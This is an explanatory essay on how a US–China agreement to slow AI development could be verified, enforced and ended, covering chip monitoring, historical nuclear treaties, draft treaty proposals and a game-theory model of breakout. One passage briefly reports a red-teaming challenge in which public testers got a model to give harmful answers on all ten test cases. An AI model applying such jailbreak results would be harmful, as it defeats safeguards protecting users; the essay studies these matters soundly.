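Giving inspectors only pass-or-fail answers would protect the model itself very well. A saved copy of a large model can take up terabytes, and one terabyte is 8 trillion bits, while a thousand pass-or-fail answers reveal at most 1,000 bits. It would protect ideas less well, because an engineer might explain a valuable training trick in a few sentences, and a long series of carefully chosen questions could gradually uncover it. Agreeing on the tests beforehand would reduce this danger but make it harder for inspectors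 to follow up on anything odd.

Monitoring AI also needs a much more complicated box. A plutonium detector can run one short program on slow, old-fashioned electronics, but re-running AI training takes fast modern chips with billions of components. The tests will have to change as AI does, and each change gives both sides something new to distrust.

### Hidden functions in the chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, which the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in the US to put location tracking into exported chips, and to claims that Nvidia could track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door. Some members of the US Congress had recently proposed making location checks compulsory.

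Several of the methods above would add the functions that Beijing said it feared in the H20. A chip that refuses to run unlicensed work can be used for verification if both governments control the licences, but if Washington alone controls them, it can shut the chip off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, but Beijing would still have to believe that the designer had not left another way to access the chip. Washington would have a similar worry about Huawei's chips, since Chinese engineers could have designed them to leave things out of their activity logs.

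Random sampling is much better at detecting a hidden training run than at detecting espionage, because hiding a large run usually means tampering with many devices, while stealing a secret may take only one. Suppose a country installs 1,000 jointly designed monitoring devices and takes 30 apart at random. If someone has altered 100 of them to conceal a training run, the chance of finding at least one is about 96 per cent. If a spy has altered a single device to leak secrets, the chance of finding it is only 3 per cent.

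The host therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on finding the altered device. It can keep all the monitoring equipment off the internet and physically limit how much data leaves the building. It can also favour instruments that can't control the chips. A power meter might give wrong readings or even be used to spy, but if it only measures current, it can't switch off a data centre, so Beijing would have less to fear from it than from a lock inside an American chip.

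## What agreements have been proposed, and how long could they hold?

Monitoring can reveal that a country is cheating, but governments also have to agree on what counts as cheating, who decides, and what happens next. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to settle these matters for nuclear weapons in 1946. The United States was ahead, the Soviet Union was working hard to catch up, and neither trusted the other, so their failure is a good test for current AI proposals.

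### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection alone could not stop countries from building atomic bombs, because the same mines and reactors can be used for power or weapons. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants, in several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would notice, and they would have similar plants and some time to respond.

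Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented an amended version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and it went no further.

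Each plan required the other side to make concessions first. Under Baruch's plan, Moscow would have stopped its bomb work and opened its territory while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, Washington would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet project. Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and probably wanted a bomb regardless. An AI agreement can improve on this order of concessions but can't make governments want restraint.

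### A ban run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty would limit training runs and unmonitored chips, and ban research into better training methods. If that research continued, reaching a given capability would take less and less compute, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year; Ho and colleagues later found a factor of six. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

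The United States and China would run the treaty through a two-member Executive Council, which could later admit other members. Countries would have 120 days to move every large group of chips into declared sites. A medium-sized training run would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Governments would also interview AI researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are about 5,000 such researchers at the top companies. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

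This draft avoids the Baruch Plan's problem with the order of concessions, since both sides would stop training and register their chips at the same time. It takes Gromyko's position on the veto, because the council acts only by consensus. Either country could therefore block a surprise inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty.

A country that met such a refusal would have to fall back on its own spies and on what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Any party with credible evidence of a serious violation could take these actions as a last resort, and the others would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues reply that countries would make such threats anyway, and that writing them down makes them clearer and limits their use. That seems right for a small state that breaks the rules,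 but it is much harder to believe that China or the United States would accept an air strike without retaliating because it had signed such a clause.

### A slower decade in the open

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a year-by-year scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its Plan A would delay superintelligence to 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI improve under a ceiling that they raise together, and pause in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They then use those AIs to work out how to control more powerful ones.

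The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the agreement would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that each side could audit. The AI Futures Project thinks the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

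The missing 1.5 per cent is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, enough for nine training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, each using more computing than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. So the estimate of a decade must depend on how much more computing it takes to invent better AI than to train a model by known methods.

Plan A and the draft ban differ most on openness. Under Plan A, companies would publish how they train their models so outsiders could spot dangerous practices and hidden biases. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open research could lead someone to a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. A co-author of Plan A replied that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments knew of such a method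 and kept it secret, each could use it without the other finding out.

How safe openness is depends largely on where better methods come from. A third commenter attributes about 90 per cent of the progress to large-scale computing, which would make openness fairly safe. But the study of new methods that Scher cites suggests that developers can work out many of them on a few chips. Both could be true if methods found with little computing improve results only on big machines.

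The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having "no actual decision procedures". Each government would regulate its own companies while the other watched. If Washington thought it safe to raise the ceiling and Beijing did not, they would have no agreed way to settle the disagreement. Under the draft ban, by contrast, the limits stay where they are unless both governments agree to change them.

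The people behind Plan A put the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 per cent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if something like Plan A happens.

### Inspectors, or a shared laboratory

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is a less ambitious model. It checks more than 700 declared sites but, unlike Baruch's proposed authority, doesn't own dangerous plants. It aims to detect a diversion of nuclear material before anyone could turn it into a weapon, which means within about a month for separated plutonium. An AI agency could likewise base its detection deadlines on how quickly a violation could become dangerous.

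The IAEA can report a violation but can't punish one. In 1993 its inspectors demanded access to suspected nuclear sites in North Korea, which responded by announcing it would leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). North Korea reversed that decision, but left for good in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Serious cases go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. An agency like this could therefore help those two countries police others, but it could do little more than publish what it found about either of them.

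A joint laboratory would be closer to the 1946 plan. People who propose one for AI often point to CERN, the physics laboratory that 12 European states founded in 1954. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. If governments prevented rival projects, a single AI project would have no competitor to undercut its safety work. Finke doubts that governments would create such a project, because it would take perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become more powerful than any member state. CERN never posed that problem, since discoveries about particles gave no member power over the others.

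### Shares in each other's companies

Bostrom's 2025 working paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that existing companies continue to develop AGI under rules set by their governments, while people and states all over the world could buy shares in them. Company law would protect foreign shareholders, and governments could add international agreements where useful. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but thinks it is more practical than an AI version of the Manhattan Project or CERN, especially if AGI is close.

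Shared ownership would make losing the race less bad. Suppose half of what a winner gains is profit and half is power, and each country owns a fifth of the other's AI companies. The winner then gets 0.9 and the loser 0.1, instead of 1 and 0. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, that lowers enmity from 1 to about 0.89. In the example of two teams that know nothing about their strength, the risk of disaster falls from 25 to 16 per cent. It doesn't fall further because the shares give the loser some of the profit but none of the power, which stays with whoever controls the AI.

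Foreign owners would also need to believe that the winner would keep paying them. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and officials in Beijing would remember that before investing national savings in American AI firms. Bostrom proposes stronger protection against expropriation, but a government with a decisive military advantage could ignore it. Open investment would therefore do more to calm a race for markets than a race for military advantage.

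| Design | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it | Who would gain most | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' ban | Large training runs, unmonitored groups of chips, research on better methods | The two governments together, or any party by force | People who think superintelligence would be a disaster | A chip register, inspectors, a list of approved methods |
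| Plan A | Models above a shared ceiling, secret frontier research | Each government at home, with the other auditing | Countries and companies that are behind | Monitoring equipment, which would take one or two years to get ready |
| Inspection agency | Whatever its treaty forbids | Governments, acting on its reports | Depends on the treaty | Trained inspectors and agreed procedures |
| Joint laboratory | Frontier work anywhere else | Its members | Members with no frontier developer of their own | A secure site and agreement on who runs it |
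| Open Global Investment | Little by itself | Courts and company boards | Investors outside the leading country | Safeguards against seizure |

### Who would lose by signing?

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Plan A would also cede it, because followers would catch up under the ceiling, and Alexander expects China to welcome an enforced tie. Plan A's supporters argue that the American lead is worth little if it ends in an AI that nobody controls. That argument will not persuade an American official who rates the danger at 1 per cent. A treaty that froze both sides where they stand would preserve the lead but keep China in second place, which is what Chinese researchers disliked about Amodei's slowdown. Under a shared ceiling, the United States would at least start with about three-quarters of the world's compute, a large advantage if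 the deal collapsed.

Kokotajlo now suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese developers depend heavily on American advances, so slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. This would avoid the deadlock of 1946 if Washington were willing to move first.

Other countries would have to join. Scher and colleagues think a deal between only the two leading countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They propose offering other states security and access to AI, and denying AI chips to those that stay out. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the chips, but China does not recognise it as a state. Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, without belonging to the NPT, and could do something similar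 for AI.

Alexander would make the remaining countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" with a share of the wealth. He calls this a nice gesture rather than a necessity, since no other country can do much with AI. Governments in India or France might see the deal as two powers dividing up the future, and would then have a reason to build their own programmes before it closed.

These agreements would give the two leading governments a great deal of power over computing and research. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They would limit abuse by requiring several countries to agree and by defining the powers narrowly. Plan A relies more on letting many companies reach the same level in public view. Neither approach removes the danger that Washington and Beijing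 would keep joint control of the chips permanently.

### How much time does a lead give?

A breakout occurs when a party to an agreement secretly or suddenly resumes forbidden development. The response window is the time between detecting a breakout and the point when it is too late to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead measures the window from the start of the breakout, so detection has to happen within it. His model shows how the window changes during a pause.

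He starts with a leader that stops while a follower keeps going. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. Let a be the progress from the follower's own research each month, δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes, and G the gap when the leader stops. The follower catches up after

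T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Suppose that the gap is 100 points, that diffusion closes 13.2 per cent of it a month, and that the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. At first the follower gains 16.6 points a month, which at a steady pace would close the gap in six months. But after six months 31 points remain, and the follower is gaining only about 7.5 a month. It needs 12 months in all.

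So a leader six months ahead could stop for a year before losing its place. This result depends heavily on diffusion, which accounts for about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Gan inferred that share from the AI Futures Project's judgement that the lead is six months and the follower would take 12 months to catch up. A follower that relied entirely on its own research, at a steady pace, would catch up in six months.

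### When is monitoring worth its cost?

Next, Gan supposes that both countries have agreed to pause. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each, an open race 1.0, a breakout that the other side fails to answer 3.2, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. These values make a prisoner's dilemma, so a country that expects no detection will cheat. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. With q as the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth

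q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2

on average. This falls to 2.5 when q is about 32 per cent. Monitors therefore don't have to be nearly certain of catching a cheat in order to deter one.

Suppose that monitors would detect a breakout at random, at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they detect it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. For that chance to reach 32 per cent, m must be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032 a month, which means an average wait of at most 31 months before detection.

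Better monitoring costs more. In Gan's example, each country pays 27m for a monthly monitoring rate of m. Restraint is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. At that rate, monitoring can deter a breakout only if the window is at least 6.9 months long.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan assumes that companies keep building data centres during the pause, and that the world's compute doubles every six months. Extra compute brings diminishing returns in research, so research capacity doubles only once a year. The models on both sides stay the same, so the visible gap doesn't change, but a secret project that starts later has more machines to use.

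| Months since the pause began | Time the follower would need to catch up (months) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause. From then on, deterring a breakout would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement. The last date at which the agreement is still worth keeping moves a long way with the assumptions:

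| Change to the example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the example ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower, still six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never worth starting |
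| The leader would end up with 55 per cent of the control after an open race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, and each can verify it | 25.5 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most in keeping the agreement. Safety research also helps because it makes the pause less dangerous, so both sides have more to lose by ending it. The more alike the two countries are, the harder the agreement is to keep, because a close rival needs less time to overtake.

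Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast for any treaty. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, a breakout would still have a 68 per cent chance of success, and a government that feared permanent defeat would want that chance to be much lower. To keep it to 10 per cent, even at the start of the pause, monitors would need a detection rate of 0.19 a month. That would cost each country 5.2 when it gains only 1.5, so monitoring would have to be less than a third as expensive as Gan assumes.

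Gan's example also treats a country as having lost once a rival passes its paused models. Yet in his simulation, a leader that ignores a breakout and pauses for the full 36 months is still the first to reach AI better than the top human experts, in month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, neither wants to cheat while the other holds back. They would still need monitoring to reassure each other, but Gan's limit would not apply.

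An agreement can also fail when racing is very dangerous. When Gan uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, an immediate race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather let a rival cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart does not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

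### How should an agreement end?

Finke looked for guidance in past treaties on arms and the environment. None of them sets a test for deciding that it has done its job and can lapse. They mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early. He therefore graded several possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | How easily rivals could check it, in Finke's view | How it could go wrong |
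|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Easily | Developers get ready to speed up on that date |
| No serious AI incidents | Easily | Safety under the limit may not last without it |
| A joint global project exists | Easily | A country whose membership is essential can hold out |
| Enough progress on safety | Moderately | Experts and governments disagree about what is enough |
| "Extraordinary events" | Poorly | Each government judges for itself |

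The conditions that are easiest to check are the least informative about whether AI has become safe. A set date will arrive whether or not the science has advanced. Finke's grade understates how hard it is to count incidents, since people will dispute whether the AI or its user was at fault, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. Malicious actors caused 211 of the 370 incidents that one database recorded in 2025.

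Progress on safety matters, but a test of it can mislead. Finke describes an experiment where paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If two governments had agreed to lift a limit based on the first result, they would have lifted it too soon.

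Extraordinary-events clauses invite early withdrawal, because each government decides for itself what is extraordinary. North Korea used one to leave the NPT, and the United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences. But Finke expects that a government with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat.

He recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties had not agreed on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend it by two years or let the agreement end. Any party could leave earlier with four months' notice, mainly in case a country outside the agreement was about to catch up. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country could catch up.

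Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement. In that time it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and it could still face attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. A small country might comply, but a nuclear power that had decided to race would be very unlikely to give up its chips first.

The two designs also have different defaults if the parties disagree about whether to continue: Finke's agreement lapses, while the draft ban's limits stay in place. A party that wants to race can therefore end Finke's agreement by refusing to extend it, but under the draft ban it needs every other party to agree to lift the limits. A government that expects to be ahead in five years will prefer Finke's version, and its rival has reason to take that into account.

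### The rush when limits end

A pause can make the next race faster if compute keeps growing in the meantime. Kokotajlo warns that if a deal broke down, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they signed it. At the growth rate in Gan's example, compute would increase about a thousandfold during a five-year pause like the one in Plan A.

Plan A proposes making the growth reversible. If the deal failed, the two sides would destroy the data centres built since it began. Each side might hold switches that could disable the other's new chips. Or each might build its new data centres in a third country near its rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee similarly proposed spreading atomic plants among several countries. In Gan's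 model, the window would shrink more slowly if the growth were reversible, because a country that broke out of the deal could count only on its old chips and any it had hidden.

The switches would also give each government a way to wreck the other's economy. In Plan A's scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, and AI does most of the remaining work. If China depended less on AI at that point, it might gain an advantage by destroying everyone's data centres, even if nobody had cheated. A false alarm, or a crisis over Taiwan, could tempt either side to use the switches. The switches also have to be installed while companies are building the data centres, because a government that already expects the deal to fail will not let its rival install them.
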